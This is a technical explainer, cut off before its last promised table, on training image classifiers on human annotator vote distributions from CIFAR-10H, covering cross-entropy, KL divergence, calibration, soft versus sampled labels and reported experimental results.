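# Training image classifiers on human label distributions, and whether they inherit human confusions

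## Human labels as probability distributions

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat, dog or truck. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which developers usually train on images with one label each. But people can disagree about the right label. If fifty people look at the same small, blurred photograph, forty may call the animal a cat and ten a dog, and a dataset that stores only "cat" omits the ten votes for dog. Some researchers therefore train classifiers on the votes themselves, so that the network learns how people's answers are split as well as which answer is most common. Much of this work uses CIFAR-10H, a set of human votes on 10,000 small photographs, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019).

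### What a classifier outputs and what it learns from

The last layer of a classifier produces one number, a score, for each class. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Suppose the blurred animal gets a cat score of 3, a dog score of 0 and other scores low enough to ignore. The output is then about 0.95 for cat and 0.05 for dog. The class with the highest probability is the model's prediction, and that probability is its confidence.

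Training moves this output towards a target, which is also a list of probabilities, one per class. A one-hot label gives probability 1 to one class and 0 to the rest. That class is usually the recorded class, which comes from the original dataset and is the one researchers normally score accuracy against. It can also be the class that most annotators chose, in which case the target is called a majority label. The two classes usually match, but CIFAR-10H, discussed below, has exceptions.

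A soft label spreads the probability over several classes. One kind is the label distribution, which gives the share of annotators who chose each class for an image. For the blurred animal, it is 0.8 cat and 0.2 dog. Other soft labels come from a formula and involve no annotators. The most common formula, label smoothing, takes a small fixed amount of probability from a one-hot label and spreads it evenly over the classes. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (2022) points out that label smoothing softens every label by the same amount, so a sharp photograph of a truck and a barely recognizable cat get equally soft labels. A label distribution differs from image to image, and it also shows which other classes annotators chose. The ten who disagreed about the blurred animal all chose dog rather than an unrelated class such as ship.

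### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how widely a distribution $p$ spreads:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where a class with probability 0 adds nothing. For the 40-to-10 vote, $H = -0.8 \ln 0.8 - 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.50$. A unanimous vote has entropy 0, an even split between cat and dog has 0.69, and an even split over ten classes has the maximum, 2.30. Researchers often use entropy as a stand-in for how hard an image is. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021), for example, divides the entropy by its maximum and counts an image as difficult above 0.3. The blurred animal scores 0.22 on that scale, so a fifth of the votes can go to another class without the image counting as difficult.

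Cross-entropy compares the target $p$ with the model's output $q$. It is the average negative log probability that the model gives to labels drawn from the target:

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

With the output of 0.95 and 0.05 it comes to $-0.8 \ln 0.95 - 0.2 \ln 0.05 \approx 0.64$. Part of that figure is no fault of the model. Even an output that matched the votes exactly would score 0.50, the entropy of the votes themselves. Subtracting this floor leaves the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

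$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k} = H(p, q) - H(p)$$

Here it is about 0.14, and it reaches zero only when the model's distribution equals the target. The choice of target decides which model looks best, even on this one image:

| Model's probability for cat | Cross-entropy to the one-hot label "cat" | Cross-entropy to the 40-to-10 votes | KL divergence from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
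| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0 |

Under the one-hot label, more confidence in the labeled class always lowers the loss. Under the votes, the loss rises faster and faster as confidence goes beyond 0.8, because the model gives ever less probability to an answer that a fifth of people chose. Cross-entropy and KL divergence both remain in use. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), a comparison of ways to train on CIFAR-10H, ranks its methods by cross-entropy to the annotators' votes and also reports the KL divergence.

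### Calibration, and against what

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For its top prediction the condition reads

$$\Pr(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{confidence} = r) = r$$

for every value of $r$. If a model says "cat" with confidence 0.95 on a hundred images, about 95 of them should be cats. Exact confidence values rarely repeat, so in practice researchers sort predictions into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between accuracy and confidence, in which each group counts according to its size:

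$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Suppose the blurred animal is one of 100 cat and dog images. The model has confidence 0.95 on 60 of them, including this one, and gets 51 right, an accuracy of 0.85. On the other 40 it has confidence 0.70 and gets 28 right, an accuracy of 0.70. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 for the first group and 0 for the second, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$.

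In this formula, "correct" normally means "equal to the recorded class", which causes trouble when people disagree. Suppose a hundred images resemble the blurred animal, each with the recorded class cat and a 40-to-10 vote. A model that reproduced the votes perfectly would have confidence 0.8 on every image and be right every time, giving it an ECE of 0.2. A model that put 0.99 on cat throughout would have an ECE of 0.01. Measured against human labels, where the frequency is the share of votes for cat, the gap is zero for the first model and 0.19 for the second, so the second model now looks worse. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that calibration to the human majority is theoretically unsound on tasks with inherent disagreement. It demonstrates the problem on a dataset of sentence pairs and proposes measures that compare a model with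 the human votes on each item. A claim that soft labels improve calibration therefore means little unless the reader knows which frequency the researchers used.

### How Peterson and colleagues built CIFAR-10H

CIFAR-10 is an older benchmark of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers train on 50,000 of the images and keep 10,000, a thousand per class, for testing. CIFAR-10H provides human votes for those 10,000 test images. The other 50,000 have only their recorded class, so anyone who wants to train on the human votes has to split the test set. *Same Target, Different Basins*, for instance, uses 80% of it for training and the rest for evaluation.

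Peterson and colleagues collected the votes on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020), a companion paper on human psychology, describes the procedure most fully. Participants first practised on 60 images from CIFAR-10's training set, in three blocks of 20, and had to repeat any block on which they scored below 75%. Each then classified 200 test images, 20 from every class. The images appeared one at a time, enlarged to 160 by 160 pixels and ringed by the ten class names, and the participant clicked a name "as quickly and accurately as possible", with no time limit. The positions of the names varied between participants. An attention check, an image with an obvious answer, followed every 20 images, and the researchers removed the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these checks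 right.

Of the 2,571 paid annotators, 2,557 remained after that removal, and they made the 511,400 judgments in the dataset. (Battleday and colleagues report 2,570 participants, but only 2,571 fits, because 2,557 remaining people judging 200 images each gives exactly 511,400.) Each image has 51 judgments on average, ranging from 47 to 63, all from different people. Fifty votes give a fairly good estimate of a label distribution. If 80% of all possible annotators would say cat, the share who say cat in a sample of fifty has a standard error of about six percentage points.

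Participants took 15 minutes on average, or at most 4.5 seconds per image, and were paid $1.50. Each session included about ten attention checks, and participants could miss two without being excluded from the data. Individual accuracy, scored against the recorded class, averaged 95% but ranged from 71% to 100%.

Peterson and colleagues deliberately chose low-resolution images because they expected people's responses to vary at 32 by 32 pixels. On sharp photographs of clearly different objects, people make so few mistakes that a modest number of votes per image carries almost no signal. CIFAR-10 also contains many images near the border between two classes, whereas more carefully curated datasets keep only good examples. Its test set was small enough to label completely, and researchers were still developing new classifiers on it. But the low resolution affects what the disagreement is about.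 Whoever photographed an animal could presumably tell what it was, so the doubt comes from the shrunken picture. Enlarging the picture for the annotators made it easier to look at but didn't restore the lost detail.

Even so, most of the images are easy. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020) puts the average vote share of an image's most popular label at 95.44%, so only about 23,000 of the half million votes went to a different label. About 34% of the images have a unanimous vote. When Battleday and colleagues split the images by entropy into three bands, about 8,800 fell into the lowest, 1,000 into the middle and 200 into the highest. Peterson and colleagues found the bulk of the uncertainty in roughly 30% of the images. The remaining images, a little over a third of the dataset, have slight disagreement, presumably a stray vote or two each. For at least one image, no annotator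 chose the recorded class, and it is impossible to tell from the votes whether the annotators or the original dataset got it wrong.

CIFAR-10H is an unusually clean dataset. *CROWDLAB* (2022), which describes a method for combining labels from several annotators, calls agreement on the full dataset unrealistically high for benchmarking such methods and uses a harder subset of the annotations for its main test. Real labelling projects tend to have far fewer annotators per image and a higher share of errors. A network trained on CIFAR-10H learns from a target with only about 5% of the probability outside the top class, so any benefits or confusions it acquires may not carry over to training on three hurried labels per image.

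Besides vote shares, the release includes data on individual votes. The version that TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distributes lists every label for each test image, along with the annotator's identifier, the reaction time and the trial's position in the session. Researchers can use this data to check whether a dissenting vote came from someone who dissents all the time, or was made too quickly to be considered.

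### Ambiguity, systematic confusion and slips

The vote share alone does not show why ten people said dog. There are at least three possible reasons, with very different consequences for a network trained on the votes.

Ambiguity is the uncertainty that remains even for a careful, knowledgeable observer because the image does not contain enough information to determine the class. A dozen dark pixels against a pale sky may be a bird or an airplane, and even an ornithologist with unlimited time could not tell which. Hechinger, Zhu and colleagues (2023) show four such CIFAR-10H images in *Human-in-the-loop*, with the recorded classes ship, frog, cat and deer, and attribute the annotators' strong disagreement to the size or quality of the picture. A split vote fairly describes what anyone can know about such an image, while a single label implies too much certainty.

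Some of the literature uses "ambiguity" differently. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reserves it for instructions that leave the right answer open and uses "impossibility" for items that lack the necessary information. Both occur in image labelling. People may label a sharp photograph of a large van differently if they have no rule for separating automobiles from trucks. Even a careful observer would remain uncertain until the instructions were improved, since a better picture would not help.

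Systematic confusion is an error that many people make on the same kind of image, so the image's features predict it. For example, someone who knows deer can recognise one without antlers, standing side-on in a green field, by its short tail and thin neck, but many hurried annotators see a horse. Battleday and colleagues found that the three pairs of classes people confuse most in CIFAR-10H are deer and horses, dogs and cats, and automobiles and trucks. A high rate of confusion could still come from ambiguous images. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) gives better evidence that people lean towards one class. It presents CIFAR-10N, a separate set of human labels for CIFAR-10 images from 747 workers. The images contain as many deer as horses and as many trucks as automobiles, yet the workers chose "horse" more often than "deer" and "automobile" more often than "truck". Random misclicks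 would not produce this imbalance, and real doubt between two equally common classes need not either. However, totals per class cannot rule out that the deer are just harder to recognise in these images.

A slip is a wrong label unrelated to the image, such as a misplaced click. For example, an annotator might recognise an airplane but accidentally click "frog", the name next to "airplane" in the ring. Because the order of the names varied between participants, slips in CIFAR-10H should be spread across the nine wrong classes.

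Measurement theory offers a similar decomposition. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as the true label plus an error with three parts:

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

The term $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ is a stable tendency of the annotator, such as a lack of expertise, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a momentary lapse from fatigue or distraction. Slips belong in $\sigma_{ijt}$, but ambiguity and systematic confusion can both end up in $\beta_j$, since both belong to the image and recur across annotators. Chew and colleagues illustrate $\beta_j$ with two annotators who make the same mistake on an ambiguous item. Their model can separate an item's difficulty from an annotator's fatigue, but a large $\beta_j$ could mean either that the item has no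 clear answer or that it has one most people miss. CIFAR-10H is also limited because nobody labelled the same image twice, so the data do not directly measure how often people would contradict their own earlier answers.

Random slips are an unlikely explanation for the 40-to-10 vote on the blurred animal, because ten slips on one image would almost never all land on "dog". Either the picture leaves a one-in-five chance that the animal is a dog, or it shows a cat that a fifth of people misread. The network gets the same training target in both cases, and can learn the pattern in either. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement among annotators of language data, distinguishes systematic from random variation because the distinction determines whether a source of disagreement is structure that a model can learn.

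Training a classifier on annotators' disagreement may improve it but may also pass on their errors. Peterson and colleagues reported better accuracy on new images and more resistance to deliberate attacks, though soft labels generated by a formula might achieve some of that without annotators. A network that learns to put 0.2 on "dog" for blurred cats can learn in the same way to put 0.6 on "horse" for deer without antlers. If most annotators made that mistake, reproducing it would lower the training loss.

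## How a classifier is trained on a label distribution

Training on annotator votes can use the same network, softmax and cross-entropy loss as ordinary training. Only the target changes, from a one-hot label to the share of votes each class received. For example, 70% of annotators might call an image a cat and 30% a dog, while the network currently assigns a probability of 0.9 to cat and 0.1 to dog. The other eight classes have no votes and negligible probability.

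### One training step

A network learns in small steps, each on a batch of perhaps a hundred images. For each image, the network computes its output $q$, and the training algorithm computes the loss against the image's target $p$. The algorithm then calculates how a slight change in each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) would change the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the training images is an epoch, and a run usually takes many epochs.

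For the example image, the loss is

$$H(p,q) = -0.7 \ln 0.9 - 0.3 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.765$$

The gradient, which is the list of the loss's derivatives, determines the direction of the shift. At the scores, or logits, it has a simple form. The logarithm of a softmax probability is $\ln q_k = z_k - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the target's probabilities add up to 1, so

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k z_k + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

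Differentiating with respect to $z_k$ gives $-p_k$ from the first term and $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $q_k$, from the second:

$$\frac{\partial H(p,q)}{\partial z_k} = q_k - p_k$$

The gradient is therefore the model's probability minus the vote share. In the example it is $+0.2$ for cat and $-0.2$ for dog. Training moves the scores against the gradient, so the cat score falls and the dog score rises. Scores of 2.20 and 0 produce the current output of 0.9 and 0.1. Subtracting the gradient would change the scores to 2.00 and 0.20, lowering the probability for cat to 0.86 and the loss to 0.69. In a real network the scores depend on the weights, so the algorithm uses the chain rule to pass $q - p$ back through the layers, and a step that lowers the loss on this image can raise it on another.

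With the majority label "cat" as the target, the gradient is $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$ for cat and $+0.1$ for dog. The same step would raise the probability for cat from 0.9 to 0.92, whereas training on the label distribution would lower it.

### Where the loss is lowest

The gradient is zero when $q$ equals $p$. To prove that no other output has an equally low loss, start from the fact that $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Put $x = q_k / p_k$ and sum over the classes that received votes:

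$$-D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{p_k > 0} p_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k} \le \sum_{p_k > 0} p_k \left( \frac{q_k}{p_k} - 1 \right) = \sum_{p_k > 0} q_k - 1 \le 0$$

The KL divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if $q_k = p_k$ for every class with votes, which leaves no probability for the other classes. The cross-entropy is the sum of this divergence and the entropy of the votes. The entropy does not depend on the model, so the loss is also lowest at $q = p$. In the example, the entropy is 0.611 and the divergence is 0.154, which add up to the loss of 0.765.

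Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that the property guarantees a correct target, but not that a given model can reach it. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so on a unanimous image the network can only approach the votes. The network also uses the same weights for every image. If it can't distinguish two images, and people voted 90 to 10 on one and 50 to 50 on the other, it gets the lowest total loss by predicting 70 to 30 for both. For a new image, which has no votes, the output depends on the votes for training images with similar features.

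The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters when the model cannot match the target. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) defends the order used here, $D(p \,\|\, q)$, because it weights each class by its share of the votes, and so heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to a class that people chose. The reverse divergence, $D(q \,\|\, p)$, is also zero at $q = p$, and it tends to favour a single class only when the model is too limited to reproduce the votes. The paper mistakenly claims that for $p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ this divergence is lowest when the model puts everything on the first class, where its value is $\ln(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$.

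### The pull towards certainty

Under the majority label, the gradient for cat is $q_{\text{cat}} - 1$, which stays negative however confident the network becomes, so training can widen the gap between the cat and dog scores without limit. The gap must be 2.2 for a cat probability of 0.9, 4.6 for 0.99, and 6.9 for 0.999. With the votes as the target, the gradient reaches zero at a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) raises two concerns about this unlimited growth. A network that learns to be fully certain on its training images may not generalize, and very large gaps make it slow to adapt because the gradient at each score never exceeds 1 in size.

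Tao and colleagues show the effect in a toy problem with the same 70-to-30 split. They trained a small network on majority labels for three clusters of points, one of which had two possible labels with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. They then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all of a trained network's scores by one number $T$. A value above 1 lowers confidence and a value below 1 raises it. Fitting $T$ to majority labels gave 0.62. This reduced the ECE measured against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but increased the ECE measured against labels drawn from the true distribution from 6.26% to 9.64%. On CIFAR-10H, a larger network was overconfident by either standard, but fitting $T$ to majority labels gave 2.03, while fitting it to the votes gave 3.18.

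Training on one-hot labels may also require a larger network. *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (2024) derives how many neurons are enough to guarantee a chosen error level. When the margin separating the classes is smaller than that error level, the number for soft labels is lower by a factor equal to the margin. Both numbers are only sufficient sizes, so they do not prove that a network trained on one-hot labels needs to be larger.

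### Softening labels with a formula

Developers can limit the pull without collecting any votes. In label smoothing, which the 2015 Inception paper introduced, an image labeled $y$ has the target

$$p_k = (1 - \epsilon)\, \mathbf{1}[k = y] + \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[k = y]$ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the smoothing. With ten classes and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the labeled class gets 0.91 and every other class 0.01, so the loss is lowest when the labeled class's logit is about 4.5 above each of the others. Keeping the label with probability 0.9 and otherwise replacing it with a class drawn uniformly at random would give the same target on average. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, $\epsilon = 0.1$ lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

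Mixup changes the images as well. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blend two random training images, pixel by pixel, and blend their one-hot labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1 - \lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1 - \lambda) y_j$$

When a cat image is blended with a dog image at $\lambda = 0.7$, the target is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Each blend's $\lambda$ is drawn at random from a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution. With a small $\alpha$, most blends are almost entirely one image, and with $\alpha = 1$ every proportion is equally likely. Training on these blends encourages the network's output to change gradually between training images, and it reduced one 18-layer network's error on CIFAR-10 from 5.6% to 4.2%. The cat-and-dog target has the same numbers as the 70-to-30 vote, but they come from a random draw and don't show whether people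 would be unsure about either photograph.

### What the votes estimate

The proof above shows that training moves a network towards the votes. Whether it should is a separate question. Peterson and colleagues begin with the purpose of training, which is low loss on images the network has not seen. Let $p(c \mid x)$ be the probability that an image which looks like $x$ belongs to class $c$. The expected loss on such an image is then

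$$-\sum_c p(c \mid x) \ln q_c(x)$$

which is a cross-entropy with $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution over possible classes $y$, as the target. Nobody knows that distribution for a photograph, so developers have to use an estimate. A one-hot label is exactly right only if every other class has probability zero. Peterson and colleagues conclude that the human label distribution is a better estimate, and predict that training on it will improve generalization and robustness.

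Their conclusion depends on the assumption, introduced with "If we expect", that the human distribution reflects the natural distribution over classes better than the single label does. This may not hold even when no annotator makes a mistake. Suppose 70% of all pictures that look like the example show cats. Annotators who knew this and always picked the likelier animal would all vote for cat. The votes would split 70 to 30 only if people's guesses varied in proportion to the odds. Human targets also contain annotators' errors as well as ambiguity, so votes can split on an image that an expert would find clear.

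The estimate does not have to be exact to be useful. The table compares two networks on new images like the example, one that reproduces the 70-to-30 vote and one that gives the majority label a confidence of 0.999.

| Share of such images that really show cats | Expected loss with 0.7 on cat | Expected loss with 0.999 on cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 2.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.001 |

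A network does better when trained on the votes if the true share is below about 0.94. Above that, it does better by ignoring the annotators' doubt, because that doubt has so little basis in the images.

Singh and colleagues make the stronger claim that where annotators legitimately disagree, the label distribution is "the correct learning target, not a noisy estimate of it". This is plausible for politeness ratings, one of the three kinds of data they use, because it is hard to say what politeness would be apart from people's judgments. But a photographed animal is a cat or a dog regardless of how people label it, and their labels are only evidence of which it is. For CIFAR-10H, the weaker claim by Peterson and colleagues is therefore easier to defend.

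### Drawing one vote at a time

A developer can also train on votes with one-hot labels only. Each time the image comes up, the program draws a class from $p$ and uses it as the label, so the example is a cat in about 70% of epochs and a dog in the rest. On average the loss is the same as with the soft label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\ln q_y\right] = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k = H(p, q)$$

The same holds for the gradient. If $e_y$ is the one-hot label for the drawn class, the gradient with respect to the scores is $q - e_y$, and its average over draws is $q - p$. In the example, the gradient for the cat score is $-0.1$ when the drawn label is "cat" and $+0.9$ when it is "dog". The weighted average is $0.7 \times (-0.1) + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.2$, as before.

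Individual draws scatter around this average, with the covariance

$$\text{Cov}_{y \sim p}\left[q - e_y\right] = \text{Diag}(p) - p p^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.21 & -0.21 \\ -0.21 & 0.21 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $\text{Diag}(p)$ is the matrix with the vote shares on its diagonal and the numbers on the right are for the example. The model's output $q$ does not appear in the formula, so the scatter persists even after the network has matched the votes. On a unanimous image it is zero. Sampling therefore adds noise to training mainly where people disagree.

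Peterson and colleagues thought the noise from sampling labels might prevent overfitting. They took eight types of network already trained on the CIFAR-10 training set and trained them further on CIFAR-10H, once with soft labels and once with a new label sampled for each image in every epoch. On held-out human votes, the two methods' cross-entropies never differed by more than 0.01. On two overlapping sets of newly collected images, sampling did as well as soft labels or better in 15 of 16 comparisons, with most differences 0.03 or less.

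The equivalence holds for any fixed weights. But each noisy step changes the weights the next step starts from, so the two procedures can end at different solutions.

### A controlled comparison on CIFAR-10H

*Same Target, Different Basins*, a 2026 workshop paper by Mirerfan Gheibi and Gashin Ghazizadeh, tests how much the choice between soft and sampled labels matters. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, from random initial weights for 200 epochs on 8,000 CIFAR-10H images and held out the rest. Besides soft and sampled labels, they tested majority labels, label smoothing, mixup and multipass. Multipass shuffles each image's votes once, then goes through them one per epoch, so every vote is used before any repeats.

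Their main measure is soft negative log-likelihood, which is the average cross-entropy to the held-out votes. They also report entropy correlation, a rank correlation between the entropy of the model's output and that of the votes. It is high when the model is uncertain on the same images as people. The table gives averages over ten random seeds, each with its own split of the images.

| Training target | Cross-entropy to votes | KL divergence from votes | Accuracy | ECE | Entropy correlation |
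|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.510 | 0.356 | 86.9% | 0.019 | 0.39 |
| Sampled labels | 0.505 | 0.352 | 87.0% | 0.019 | 0.39 |
| Majority labels | 0.728 | 0.575 | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 0.473 | 85.9% | 0.060 | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 0.553 | 0.399 | 88.2% | 0.098 | 0.25 |

Soft and sampled labels perform about equally well, as expected from the mathematics, and none of the small differences between them is statistically significant. Multipass scored about the same, at 0.494 over five seeds. Soft labels cut the KL divergence by 38% compared with majority labels, but the network's predictions still differ greatly from the human votes. The paper does not specify whether its ECE measures confidence against the recorded class or against human labels, so the drop from 0.070 to 0.019 is harder to interpret.

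Mixup had the best accuracy and did slightly better than soft labels (0.150 against 0.155) on the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. The advantage of human votes over mixup therefore depends on the measure. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh do not state the strength of either mixup or label smoothing, and a different setting might have narrowed the gaps. Kohli (2026) provides some evidence on this for smoothing in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, a study of language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Across five smoothing strengths from 0.05 to 0.5, the entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, while training on the votes of 100 annotators reached 0.64. Strong smoothing came closer to the votes on the most contested items, but its KL divergence on clear items was more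 than twice that of training on the votes.

An accuracy of 87% is low for CIFAR-10. The 18-layer network of Zhang and colleagues reached 94.4% without mixup, but it learned from 50,000 images. The CIFAR-10H comparison used a network trained on little data, which may benefit unusually from extra information in the labels. Singh and colleagues kept an extensively pretrained image model fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it, using 1,103 CIFAR-10H images selected to include many contested ones. Soft labels lowered the KL divergence by about a third, from 0.596 to 0.406, with no significant change in accuracy. The better match to human votes does not seem to depend on training the network from scratch.

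Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also ran a control in which they shuffled the label distributions between images before sampling labels from them. Accuracy fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and cross-entropy rose to 2.297, close to the 2.303 that results from giving every class a probability of 0.1. But the ECE was 0.029, better than with majority labels, because the network's low confidence matched its low accuracy.

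The collapse doesn't show that the disagreement among annotators is useful for training. Shuffling can give an image of a ship the votes for a frog, which destroys the main label as well as the disagreement, and any network trained on such labels would fail. A control that isolates the value of the disagreement would have to keep each image's top class and change only the pattern of disagreement, for instance by shuffling votes among images of cats.

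### How many votes the target needs

If 70% of annotators would label an image "cat", the share observed in a sample of five votes has a standard error of 0.20, and all five votes are "cat" about one time in six. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated smaller datasets by drawing 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image from the CIFAR-10H distributions. The table gives the cross-entropy to the votes, averaged over five seeds.

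| Votes per image | Soft labels | Sampled labels | Multipass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Soft labels from just five votes per image give about two thirds of the improvement from majority labels (0.728) to the full distribution (0.510), although those two figures come from the ten-seed comparison. Kohli found a similar pattern on the language task. Ten annotators gave 87–95% of the possible improvement in KL divergence, while the entropy correlation took between 20 and 50 annotators to level off. KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the top class, which a few votes estimate well, whereas entropy also depends on the small shares. Kohli expects this difference between measures to carry over to other tasks, but not the exact numbers.

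One-hot labels drawn from the votes beat soft labels in every row of the table, but the statistical support is thin. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared three one-hot methods with soft labels at four vote counts. The third method was multipass with a different shuffle. In 9 of the 12 comparisons, all five seeds favoured the one-hot method, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.031, the lowest that five pairs can produce. A correction for 12 comparisons would require the smallest p-value to be about 0.004 or lower, so no result could have passed. The comparisons are also not independent, because they share the same soft-label runs and two of the methods are nearly identical.

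The paper's explanation is that one-hot labels help when a few votes estimate the distribution badly. The gains were larger on images where the drawn votes were further from the full distribution, but the correlation was only 0.05 to 0.16. The averages fit the explanation less well, because sampled labels lead by 0.026 with five votes but by 0.034 with fifty, when the estimate is much better. Soft labels also do worse with fifty votes than with twenty-five, which suggests that chance variation between runs is about as large as the effect.

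How often the program draws a new label has a clearer effect. The cross-entropy was 0.503 with a fresh draw every epoch. It rose to 0.546 when each label was kept for 5 epochs, to 0.605 for 10 and to 0.669 for 50, and every slower schedule was worse in all five seeds. A network with millions of weights can memorize a label that stays the same for long enough. The risk is much smaller when few parameters are being fitted. Tao and colleagues found that a single annotation per image set the temperature of a trained network as well as the full distribution did, because the temperature is one number shared by all images and cannot store the label of any one of them.

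### Flatter minima

Sampled and soft labels led to similar scores but different solutions. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh measured the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply it rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The largest curvature in any direction was 105 for sampled labels and 242 for soft labels, and the curvature summed over all directions was about 1,630 and 4,950, respectively. When they moved the weights in a straight line from one solution to the other, the loss rose by about 2, so the two solutions lie in separate low-loss regions.

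The network trained on shuffled votes reached the flattest minimum but had learned almost nothing, although researchers often associate flat minima with better generalization. Multipass led to minima as flat as those from random sampling, and the paper presents this as evidence that randomness alone does not cause the flatness. But multipass also changes an image's one-hot label from epoch to epoch, so its gradients fluctuate in much the same way.

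Sampled labels have so far had a small practical benefit, making the network slightly better at detecting images that belong to none of its ten classes. When these unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with other classes, an unfamiliar image scored higher than a familiar one on a common uncertainty measure 81.9% of the time after training on sampled labels, compared with 81.0% after training on soft labels.

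## Gains in accuracy, robustness and calibration

The claim that training on human votes makes a better classifier goes back to the experiments Peterson and colleagues published with CIFAR-10H. They trained eight convolutional networks, the usual design for image classifiers at the time, on the label distributions and separately, as a control, on the recorded classes. Every network started from random weights. The researchers ran each training ten times, using 9,000 of the 10,000 images and holding out a different 1,000 each time, and averaged the results.

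### Accuracy on unfamiliar images

If human votes capture what an image resembles as well as what it is, they should help most on images unlike the training set. Peterson and colleagues tested this prediction on datasets increasingly different from CIFAR-10H. The most similar was the CIFAR-10 training set, whose 50,000 images they could use for testing because the networks had trained on the test set. Next were two versions of CIFAR-10.1, each with 2,000 newer images from the same source, and 210,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. The least similar was ImageNet-Far, built from ImageNet categories that fit the classes only loosely, so that ibexes and gazelles count as deer and zebras as horses. The table gives averages over the eight networks for the most and least similar datasets.

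| Test images | Accuracy, one-hot labels | Accuracy, human votes | Cross-entropy to recorded class, one-hot labels | Cross-entropy to recorded class, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training set | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy rose for every network on every collection, so even a one-point gain is unlikely to be luck. Peterson and colleagues stress that the gain grows as the test images become less like the training images. It doubles in percentage points from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-Far, but the networks also make mistakes about three times as often on ImageNet-Far. The share of errors prevented by training on human votes is slightly smaller there, at about 4% compared with 6% on CIFAR-10.

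The cross-entropy changed much more. The networks trained on one-hot labels scored 2.9 on ImageNet-Far, worse than the 2.30 they would have scored by giving every class a probability of 0.1. They picked the right class half the time, but they were too confident when they were wrong. If their correct answers added almost nothing to the loss, their wrong answers had an average loss of about 5.7, which corresponds to a probability of 0.003 for the recorded class. The same calculation for the networks trained on human votes gives 3.7, or a probability of 0.025. On held-out CIFAR-10H images, training on votes also made the networks far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Some of the extra caution on ImageNet-Far is appropriate, since an ibex is a wild goat and "deer" is not really the right answer.

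A second experiment used stronger networks, the eight that Peterson and colleagues had already trained on CIFAR-10's training set. They fine-tuned these networks (continued their training) on 9,000 CIFAR-10H images with one kind of label or the other. The table shows the resulting cross-entropy, averaged over the eight networks.

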